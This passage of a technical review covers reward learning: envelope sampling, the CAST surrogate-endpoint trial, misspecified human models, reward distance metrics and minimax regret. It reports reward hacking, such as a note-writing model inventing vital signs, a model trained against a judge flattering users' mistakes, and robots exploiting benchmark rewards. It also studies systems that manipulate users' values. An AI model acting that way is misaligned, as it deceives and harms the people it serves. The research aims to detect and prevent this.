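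If expert judgements are expensive, a developer may have only one chance to collect them. Responses from the current model rarely include the ones that the reward model overrates, so *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes "envelope sampling" to choose which responses the experts see. The method considers every reward within a set distance of the current reward model. For each response, it finds the highest probability that training on any of these rewards would give it, then samples responses in proportion to those probabilities. This minimises the largest density ratio between any of the possible trained policies and the sampling distribution.

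In one experiment, a language model wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scoring the notes rewarded completeness, including vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions using only eight notes labelled by experts, and the note-writing model then trained against the revised judge.

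| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A second experiment used trivia questions and a judge that rewarded agreeing with the user's mistakes. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, but was 2.1% after the same number on envelope samples.

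The method assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues admit developers usually can't verify. The "expert" in the medical experiment was a stronger language model, not a doctor. Still, the results strongly support collecting labels on outputs the model is likely to produce after optimisation, as well as on those it produces now.

### Suppressed heartbeats and higher mortality

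Surrogate endpoints in medicine are a close counterpart to the learned reward. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors used suppression of these beats as a surrogate for survival. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed them very effectively.

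The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether these drugs also saved lives. Before randomisation, doctors checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, so everyone in this comparison had responded well by the surrogate measure. Debra Echt and colleagues published the final report on the two drugs in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

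Extra beats are partly a sign of damaged heart muscle, which is itself dangerous and was not repaired by the drugs. The drugs also slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heart, and in a damaged heart this can set off a fatal rhythm. Records of untreated patients could not reveal that danger. In those records, patients with few extra beats mostly had healthier hearts, but the trial produced patients who had few extra beats because of a drug and whose hearts were still damaged.

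Two assumptions together would have licensed the surrogate. The drug must affect survival only through the extra beats, and no unrecorded factor may influence both the beats and survival. If $a$ is the treatment, $s$ the frequency of extra beats and $y$ survival, then

$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(y \mid s)\, P(s \mid do(a))$$

Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die, compared with 3% of those with few, and only 20% of patients still have frequent extra heartbeats after taking a drug. The formula predicts a death rate of $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 3\% = 4.4\%$. In CAST, the first assumption failed because the drugs affected the heart directly, and the second probably failed because of heart damage.

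In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a related test: once the surrogate is known, also knowing which treatment a patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. Researchers can check this only in trials that record both the surrogate and the outcome. A surrogate that passes for one drug may fail for another with different side effects, so it is more credible if it has predicted the outcome across several kinds of treatment. For example, lowering blood pressure has prevented strokes in trials of several classes of drug.

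For a language model, the learned score is the surrogate and training is the treatment. The score may track quality well among ordinary responses, but training can raise it without improving quality, for example by teaching the model to invent a patient's blood pressure. The danger is in one respect greater than with a drug. While encainide's side effects had nothing to do with how doctors counted heartbeats, training reinforces whatever raises the score, including responses the reward model overrates by mistake.

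## Wrong models of choice and values that differ between settings

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that people choose according to a specified model, such as Bradley-Terry, and that they want the same things in the target environment as in the source. Neither assumption is ever exactly true, so it matters under which violations a learned reward can still be trusted.

### Values or biases

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributes every mistake to random noise may conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Most people would say the student underestimated how long the work would take.

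Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. If a driver always turns left, at least three pairs fit:

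| Planner | Reward for turning left |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 |
| Takes the worst action | −1 |
| Turns left whatever the reward | Anything |

Watching the driver after the roads change can narrow down the reward when the planner is known, but not when it is unknown. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the worst outcome gives the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

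They also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no policy can guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. If turning left and turning right could each be worth anything from −1 to 1, always turning left risks a regret of 2, and choosing by coin toss still risks a regret of 1.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. That doesn't help here, because a program for the reversed pair is only a couple of minus signs longer than one for the original. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a realistic account of someone's values and biases is probably more complicated than a planner that just reproduces the behaviour. This argument is weaker, because human behaviour is itself very complicated, and the shortest description of it might well include real motives and biases. Even then, the program for the reversed pair would be only slightly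 longer than the one for the original.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. In an experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people explained a character's behaviour mostly by preferences or false beliefs. A model that inferred preferences and beliefs together ranked the same three explanations highest as people did. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they did not learn from behaviour alone.

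### How much an engineer has to assume

The impossibility result places no restrictions on the planner, so a modest assumption about the planner may be enough to avoid it. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) points out that anyone who knew the planner could infer preferences from behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, assuming that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the engineer already knows the reward in some tasks. Either of these further assumptions rules out the reversed pair.

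Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used to approximate the planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the gain. Better networks may reduce this problem. However, the assumption that people plan similarly across tasks is a strong one, because they may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, make a more encouraging case for models that are only roughly right. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights in the true reward and $\hat\theta$ the learned ones. Let $\pi^*$ be the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the behaviour that the model predicts. Under their assumptions,

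$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

where $c$ is larger when behaviour is more sensitive to the weights. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The main assumption, log-concavity, means roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward, both with simulated biases and with people playing a lunar-landing game.

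Without log-concavity, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the learned weights badly wrong. The proof uses a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely in practice. A bigger difficulty is that the bound depends on the gap between the person and the model at the true reward. An engineer who doesn't know that reward can't measure the gap, and so must still assume that people are roughly rational.

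Skalse and Abate ask a stricter question, namely which mistakes about behaviour are safe whatever the true reward happens to be.

| Behaviour the algorithm assumes | How the person differs | What is still guaranteed in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Different level of noise | The correct ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any pattern in which the best actions are the most frequent and every action sometimes occurs | The correct best policies |
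| Entropy-regularised | Different weight on the randomness bonus | The correct ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Any difference | Nothing |
| Any of these | Different discount factor, or different beliefs about the dynamics | Nothing |

The second row is good news because it covers many kinds of imperfect behaviour. The last row is more worrying because, on a scale where the largest distance between two rewards is 1, even a tiny mistake about the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one. As with changes in dynamics, this happens only when some rewards are extreme compared with the differences that matter, so the theorem doesn't imply that small mistakes usually cause large errors in the learned reward. Hong and colleagues get a better result because they assume more, including that a correct model of the person would identify the reward.

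Mistakes about discounting are hard to avoid. Shah and colleagues note that people typically prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, yet some of them prefer \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow. No constant discount factor can explain both choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows which rewards remain possible when an algorithm models such people correctly.

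### Mistakes that do no harm until the setting changes

Suppose someone can eat at a café next door, which is worth 3 to them, or at a restaurant three steps away, which is worth 4. On reflection they would discount each step by a factor of 0.9, which makes the restaurant worth $0.9^3 \times 4 \approx 2.92$ from where they start, so the café is the better choice. But they are impatient and act as if the factor were 0.5. The restaurant then seems worth only 0.5, and they choose the café 92% of the time.

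An engineer who knows what the café is worth, and assumes a factor of 0.9, infers that the restaurant meal is worth only 0.69. This error causes no regret in the source, because the planner also chooses the café. In the target, both places are next door and the restaurant is better by 1, but the planner still goes to the café. More data from the source would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong number.

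*Human irrationality* (2021) finds the same kind of failure in simulations where short-sighted people can see only the nearer of two rewards. An algorithm that assumes these people are noisily rational undervalues the farther reward. Across several biases, using the wrong model of behaviour harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases made the reward easier to infer when the algorithm accounted for them.

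An engineer can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a plainer, cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

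In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what a person wants. Suppose a driver knows of two roads, one with two potholes and one with three, and takes the one with two. The engineer's map omits the road with three potholes but includes two roads the driver doesn't know about, one with no potholes and one with a single pothole. The driver seems to have picked the worst road on the map, so the robot infers that the driver likes potholes. In the same town and with the same map, the robot takes the road with two potholes and does no worse than the driver, but in a town with a ten-pothole road, it takes that one.

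Freedman and colleagues used small grid worlds to test five kinds of mistake a robot can make about which options a person was choosing from. The median loss was zero for all five, because the robot usually ended up with the same policy as it would have without the mistake. The average loss was much higher when, as in the pothole example, the best option was missing from the person's list and the person's and robot's lists each contained an option the other lacked. If the person would have made the same choice from either list, and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped, the mistake helps as often as it hurts, and the expected loss is exactly zero.

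Comparisons largely avoid this problem, since the engineer decides which two responses a rater sees. It can still arise if raters skim long responses, because a rater who misses a false claim will seem not to mind it.

### The case for stable tastes, and the case against

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that researchers should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for changes in prices, incomes or skills to explain changes in behaviour. On their account, someone who comes to love classical music has the same tastes as before but has become better at listening, so each hour of music gives more enjoyment. Their main reason was that researchers can explain any behaviour after the fact by saying that tastes changed, so they learn little from such explanations. Prices and skills, by contrast, can often be measured.

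This is a sensible rule for research, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of transfer. The reward stays the same only if the state includes musical skill, and data from beginners contain no information about how much an expert would enjoy an opera.

Psychologists have found changes that are harder to explain this way. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of winning a little and the other with a low chance of winning a lot. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect was an artefact of the experiments, but it persisted under their controls. A reward model would rank the safer bet first if it were fitted to the choices, and the riskier bet first if it were fitted to the prices. Slovic and others concluded that people often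 construct a preference when asked for it instead of recalling one they already have.

Preferences that people construct when asked can still be partly consistent. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Higher digits led to higher offers, but people still offered more for the better version of a product than for the worse one. A model of which product people prefer may therefore transfer to a new setting even when a model of how much they would pay does not.

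The evidence on whether attitudes to risk and time are stable is mixed. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. People's descriptions of their own attitude to risk were only weakly related to how they behaved in games for money. Among 109 people who repeated the tests six months later, a general factor based mainly on the descriptions was very stable, but behaviour in the games was less stable. Over two years, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger tracked how about 1,400 people chose between earlier and later payments. The average level of patience did not change, and individuals were fairly consistent by the standards of such studies, but some changed noticeably. An engineer can therefore more safely assume that a group's average preference will stay the same than that each member's will, or that two ways of measuring a preference will agree.

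### Values that depend on context

A passenger may like fast driving when late and slow driving otherwise. Recording whether the passenger is late can make the reward the same function every day. The engineer can then make the usual claim about where the learned reward can be trusted, provided that the source data include both late and punctual passengers.

The bets are harder to handle. An engineer could record whether people chose a bet or named a price, and fit a single reward to both kinds of answer. But when a planner picks a bet on someone's behalf, that person neither chooses nor names a price, so the engineer has to decide which kind of answer better reflects what the person wants before using the reward. Collecting more answers of both kinds would not settle that.

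### Values that change over time

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

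Much of this may be noise, which a Bradley-Terry model already allows for. Lasting change is a greater threat to transfer, and there was some sign of it. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. One kind of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. But two weeks is a short time to look for lasting change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that people become more self-controlled and more focused on the long term over adulthood. It also cites evidence that making a choice can itself change a preference, mostly when the preference was weak or uncertain.

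The engineer can still state a licence if the rewards change slowly. If no reward has moved by more than $\delta$ since the source data were collected, the policy that was best then has a regret of at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the bound is 1. Asking some of the source questions again later would help check the assumption.

Measuring a change doesn't show whether the system should follow it. Some people in the kidney study relied on fewer features in later sessions. Their later answers are better than their earlier ones if they had worked out what mattered to them, but worse if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. This is the same problem as separating values from biases, but within one person over two weeks.

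### Values that the system influences

A deployed system can also change the values it is supposed to serve. In the causal diagram for a learned reward, this adds an arrow from the policy to the judge's traits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this influence in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each of a person's possible states of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

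In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. His original values rate this at −100 each time, and his new values rate it at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original values. The best policy depends on which values the engineer uses to score the system:

| Values used | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Bob's values at each moment | Convert him, if the system plans at least three steps ahead |
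| Bob's values at the end | Convert him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's values at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him converted if he started that way |
| All the values he could come to hold | Leave him alone, because any other policy is worse by his original values |

Over three steps, the first row gives $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to this case, and that standard RLHF resembles the second row, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it over a long period resembles the third row. This can also fail, as in another example where Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one, and a system that serves his original ambition keeps him writing even though he is miserable.

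A shorter planning horizon rules out slow manipulation but not clickbait, which works in a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. Adding Bob's state of mind to the state, as Stigler and Becker might suggest, makes the mathematics tidy. An engineer could then predict exactly how Bob would rate each policy at each moment, but still wouldn't know which ratings should count. The numbers alone aren't enough to decide, because the same −100 and +100 might make the influence look like good teaching if the system were encouraging a reluctant child to practise the piano.

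Someone must therefore decide whose values count before an engineer can say when a learned reward can be trusted here. One option is to allow only policies that leave people's values to develop as they would have without the system. A reward learned from people who had never used the system could then still apply, subject to the earlier conditions. Another option is to require that a policy be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to hold. Either rule protects Bob, but a tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful largely because it changes people. The first rule would forbid much of its work, and the second would allow that work only where it meets the standard by both the person's old values and their new ones.

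## Testing a learned reward and bounding the harm if it is wrong

An engineer can test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does, but a good result may be luck. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and an agent that has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome for the user. A bad result is also hard to interpret, because the training algorithm may be at fault rather than the reward. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare a learned reward directly with the true one.

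### Three distances between rewards

Potential shaping and rescaling would distort a simple subtraction, so the main methods first put both rewards into a standard form.

Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC, removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all independent. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $r(s,a,s')$ and the average of $r(s,A,S')$ equally, so the change cancels, and the potential of $s'$ cancels similarly. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen mix of transitions, and reports the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and exact opposites a distance of 1.

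This procedure assumes nothing about the dynamics. Gleave and colleagues prove that, under any dynamics, regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert r^*\rVert}{1-\gamma} \times \text{distance}$$

where $\lVert r^*\rVert$ measures the size of the true reward. The condition is that neither reward's best policy ever makes a transition more than $K$ times as common as it is in the chosen mix. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a $K$ of 10, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 times the size of the reward, so only a tiny distance guarantees much.

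Independent random states produce impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. That example comes from Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, who point out that a learned reward's value for such a transition is arbitrary because the training data contain nothing like it. Their method, DARD, draws next states from a model of the dynamics:

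$$r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar after deployment, but an engineer worried about transfer can't assume that. EPIC covers new dynamics, but only by using values that a learned reward can't reliably supply. Wulfe and colleagues also give no regret bound for DARD.

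Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove a second ambiguity as well. As in the braking example, two rewards can differ for each next state but have the same average for each action. One version of STARC picks any fixed policy $\pi$, calculates its state values $V^\pi$, and replaces the reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

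It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The dynamics $P$ can be those of the target if the engineer knows them or can sample from them.

For a given finite environment, the STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a share of the gap in value between the best and worst policies. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC lacks both properties. EPIC's regret bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same value. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference.

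The three-state example shows the differences between the methods well. The true reward gives 1 for L, while the learned reward gives −8 for L and 1 for each step in X. The table puts STARC on the same 0 to 1 scale.

| | Source | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | 1, the largest possible |
| EPIC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| DARD | 1 | 1 |
| STARC | 0 | 1 |

For EPIC, all transitions have equal weight, and X and Y each have a second action that also does nothing. If $\pi$ chooses L half the time, STARC turns both rewards into 0.5 for L and −0.5 for R in the source. After the swap, the true reward still gives these values, but the learned one gives −8.5 for L and 8.5 for R. EPIC's warning about the swap is correct, but it would be the same if the roads stayed as they were. DARD gives a false alarm in the source because its last term includes the reward for moving from Y to X, which never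 happens.

### How well the distances predict failure

Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for steering a point around a wall to a goal, then moved the wall. They trained new policies on each reward in both mazes. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, computed from transitions of a policy that moved at random in the original maze.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return in original maze | Return after wall moved |
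|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance predicted success in both mazes for every reward except Mirage, which Gleave and colleagues designed to make it fail. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely goes there, but a policy trained on Mirage does. Adding an expert's transitions, which go around the wall, to the random policy's raised Mirage's distance to 0.40. No test that treats the reward as a black box can detect errors on transitions it doesn't include.

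Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC can rank rewards wrongly without any such design. On a simulated robot arm, it rated a reward fitted to preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to reward labels (distances of 0.165 and 0.182), but the policies trained on them scored 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but the gap between its distances (0.064 and 0.050) was small given the difference in scores. DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as they do for a robot that moves in very small steps.

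Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that EPIC and DARD distances had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, compared with 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. On the robot arm, STARC's estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been zero. The estimated distance to the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. Estimates with errors this large can still rank rewards, but they can't support a regret bound.

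Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing STARC's state values can take about as much computation as training a policy. They also show that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when many transitions are missing from the sample. In an example with eight states, EPIC's standard form should have been zero however the reward was shaped, but with 77% of the transitions missing, it varied with a standard deviation of 7.4. Their distance, SRRD, relies less on transitions outside the sample.

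A reward can work well even if it is far from the reference reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote rewards for simulated robots and revised them after seeing the results. The EPIC distance between these rewards and each benchmark's own reward barely correlated with how well the trained robots did (−0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another). One likely reason is that a robot can learn to open a drawer from many different rewards, and some are easier to learn from than the benchmark's own.

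The greater obstacle is that these distances, like regret, require the true reward, so *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data sets that include it. For engineers without it, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in large clusters of similar rewards. This could expose a faulty algorithm, but if all the methods learned from the same junction, they may learn the same wrong reward.

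### Keeping every reward that fits

Researchers commonly add assumptions until only one reward is left, as Skalse and colleagues observed in their work on reward ambiguity. Partial identification instead keeps every reward that fits and reports the range of answers they imply. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) does this for predictions about behaviour and welfare, and shows how mild restrictions on payoffs narrow the range.

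In the simulation of a firm deciding whether to enter a market, the firm's response to a 10% cut in its entry cost is not identified. If a researcher assumes only that the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value are not negative, the entry cost could be anywhere from 0 to 113.5, so the cut could be worth from 0 to 11.35. The predicted chance of entry when demand is low would lie between 73.0% and 99.8%. If the researcher also knows from records that the scrap value is at most 20, the entry cost is at most 18.5 and the cut is worth at most 1.85. The cut's true value, 0.9, lies within both ranges.

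When the outcome is a single number, the possible answers form an interval, and a computer can find its ends by searching for the smallest and largest values that fit. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (2020), an earlier version of the work, applied the method to the export decisions of Colombian manufacturers, and adding restrictions again narrowed the range. The 2024 supplement also allows the discount factor and the noise distribution to be unknown.

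Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, study how predictions depend on the assumed distribution of the noise. Economists usually choose this distribution for convenience, then use it both to estimate payoffs and to predict behaviour. Christensen and Connault consider every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the usual one, keep those that can still explain the observed choices, and find the smallest and largest predictions. As the allowed distance grows, the range of predictions approaches what the data imply with no assumption about the noise's distribution.

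Even predictions that don't depend on which reward is correct can depend on the assumed noise distribution. If an expert takes L 73% of the time, the usual model predicts that they will take it 27% of the time after a toll of 2. If the noise instead follows a normal distribution with the same spread, the prediction is 31%. If the noise can follow any distribution, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 73%.

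### A written reward as evidence about one environment

People who write a reward by hand usually consider only some of the situations it will apply to. An engineer who never saw a cyclist on the test track may give cyclists no weight, and the car's planning software could then choose actions in the city as if hitting one didn't matter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind, while remaining uncertain about what they would want in others.

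*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption, which is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by what they truly want. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $\tilde\pi$ the policy it produces there, a simple version is

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \;\propto\; P(r^*)\,\frac{e^{\beta J_{\text{source}}(\tilde\pi;\, r^*)}}{Z(r^*)}$$

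where a higher $\beta$ means a more careful designer, and $Z(r^*)$ makes the probabilities of all the rewards the designer could have written add up to 1.

Suppose the designer in the three-state example writes a reward of 1 for taking L. The designer may want exactly that, or may want the agent to reach X, with each step there worth 1/9. Every source policy has the same value under both intentions, so the written reward doesn't change the probability of either one, however careful the designer was.

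*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that inverse reward design reduced the exploitation of badly written rewards in experiments, because the agent avoided risks in unfamiliar states. This protection extends only to features the agent can represent. If its description of a street doesn't distinguish cyclists from parked cars, it has no uncertainty about cyclists that would make it more cautious around them.

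### Choosing when several rewards are possible

A planner with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible rewards needs a rule for acting on them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \max_{\pi'} \big[J(\pi'; r) - J(\pi; r)\big]$$

After the swap in the three-state example, L is better by 1 under the true reward, and R is better by 17 under the learned one. If both rewards are possible, the rule therefore picks R. This is the wrong choice under the true reward, but the planner accepts a possible loss of 1 to avoid a possible loss of 17. (Choosing R only 17 times in 18, at random, would lower the worst expected regret slightly, to 0.94.)

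These numbers depend on which rewards the engineer allows. If X has potential $\phi$, L is worth $1 + 0.9\phi$ after the swap and R is worth $-0.9\phi$, so L is better by $1 + 1.8\phi$.

| Potentials allowed at X | Worst regret of L | Worst regret of R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.8 | 1 | L |
| −10 to 0 | 17 | 1 | R |
| −100 to 0 | 179 | 1 | R |
| −10 to 10 | 17 | 19 | L |

A potential of $\phi$ corresponds to a reward of $-0.1\phi$ for each step in X, so the limits are claims about how much the driver could like or dislike being there. If the limits allow for a driver who dislikes X as much as the learned reward implies they like it, the choice reverses. More demonstrations at the original junction can't settle how the driver feels about X, but asking them might.

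Some IRL methods now work with sets of candidate rewards. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers the one under which a policy has the largest regret. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints to shrink the set, then selects the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy known to be poor. This sensibly discards uninformative rewards, such as zero everywhere, but it can't choose between the two rewards in the example because, for any source policy, both put the demonstrators ahead by the same amount.

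### Checks before deployment

The easiest check is to train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, in the environment where the reward was learned. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards scored about −5, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27 and −31. The rewards were adequate only for the transitions the original policies made.

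Predicting what people do in a held-out environment, as Todd and Wolpin did with the Mexican school subsidy, is a more demanding test. It can expose a reward that has absorbed the dynamics of the environment it was learned in, but only if the held-out environment differs in a way that matters. For example, moving a wall won't show how the reward accounts for cyclists.

The score used in the test can also be wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl achieved over 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. Another robot did well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

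A small sample of judgements from the target can detect common errors. If a reward model agrees with people on all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the engineer can be 95% confident that it is wrong on no more than about 1% of such cases. Optimisation can make those rare errors common, so the sample should include outputs from the trained policy. The engineer needs fewer judgements if the questions are well chosen. For example, about 50 comparisons of a step in X with a step in Y would distinguish the two rewards in the three-state example around 95% of the time, provided that judges consider only the step itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds of feedback, so the average regret per round falls as feedback accumulates.

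Judges also have to be able to see what matters. A video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing, and recording more videos wouldn't change that. When two of the benchmark's authors watched videos and rated whether the robot had completed its task, their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation, but only 0.36 for assisting patients and 0.26 for the humanoid. Two raters are too few to show how people in general would judge.

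Finally, the planner can act alone when the same action is best under all the candidate rewards, and otherwise ask a person. After the swap, it would ask whether to turn left or right. By the minimax standard, asking is worthwhile if it loses less than the 1 that the planner would otherwise risk. If the engineer allows every reward that fits, the planner may have to ask about nearly every change that affects its choices, so asking is practical only if the set of candidates is reasonably narrow. But a narrow set can leave out the true reward, and the planner won't ask about a mistake that all the candidates share. If none of them depends on whether children are nearby, cornering hard outside a school may score best under all of them.
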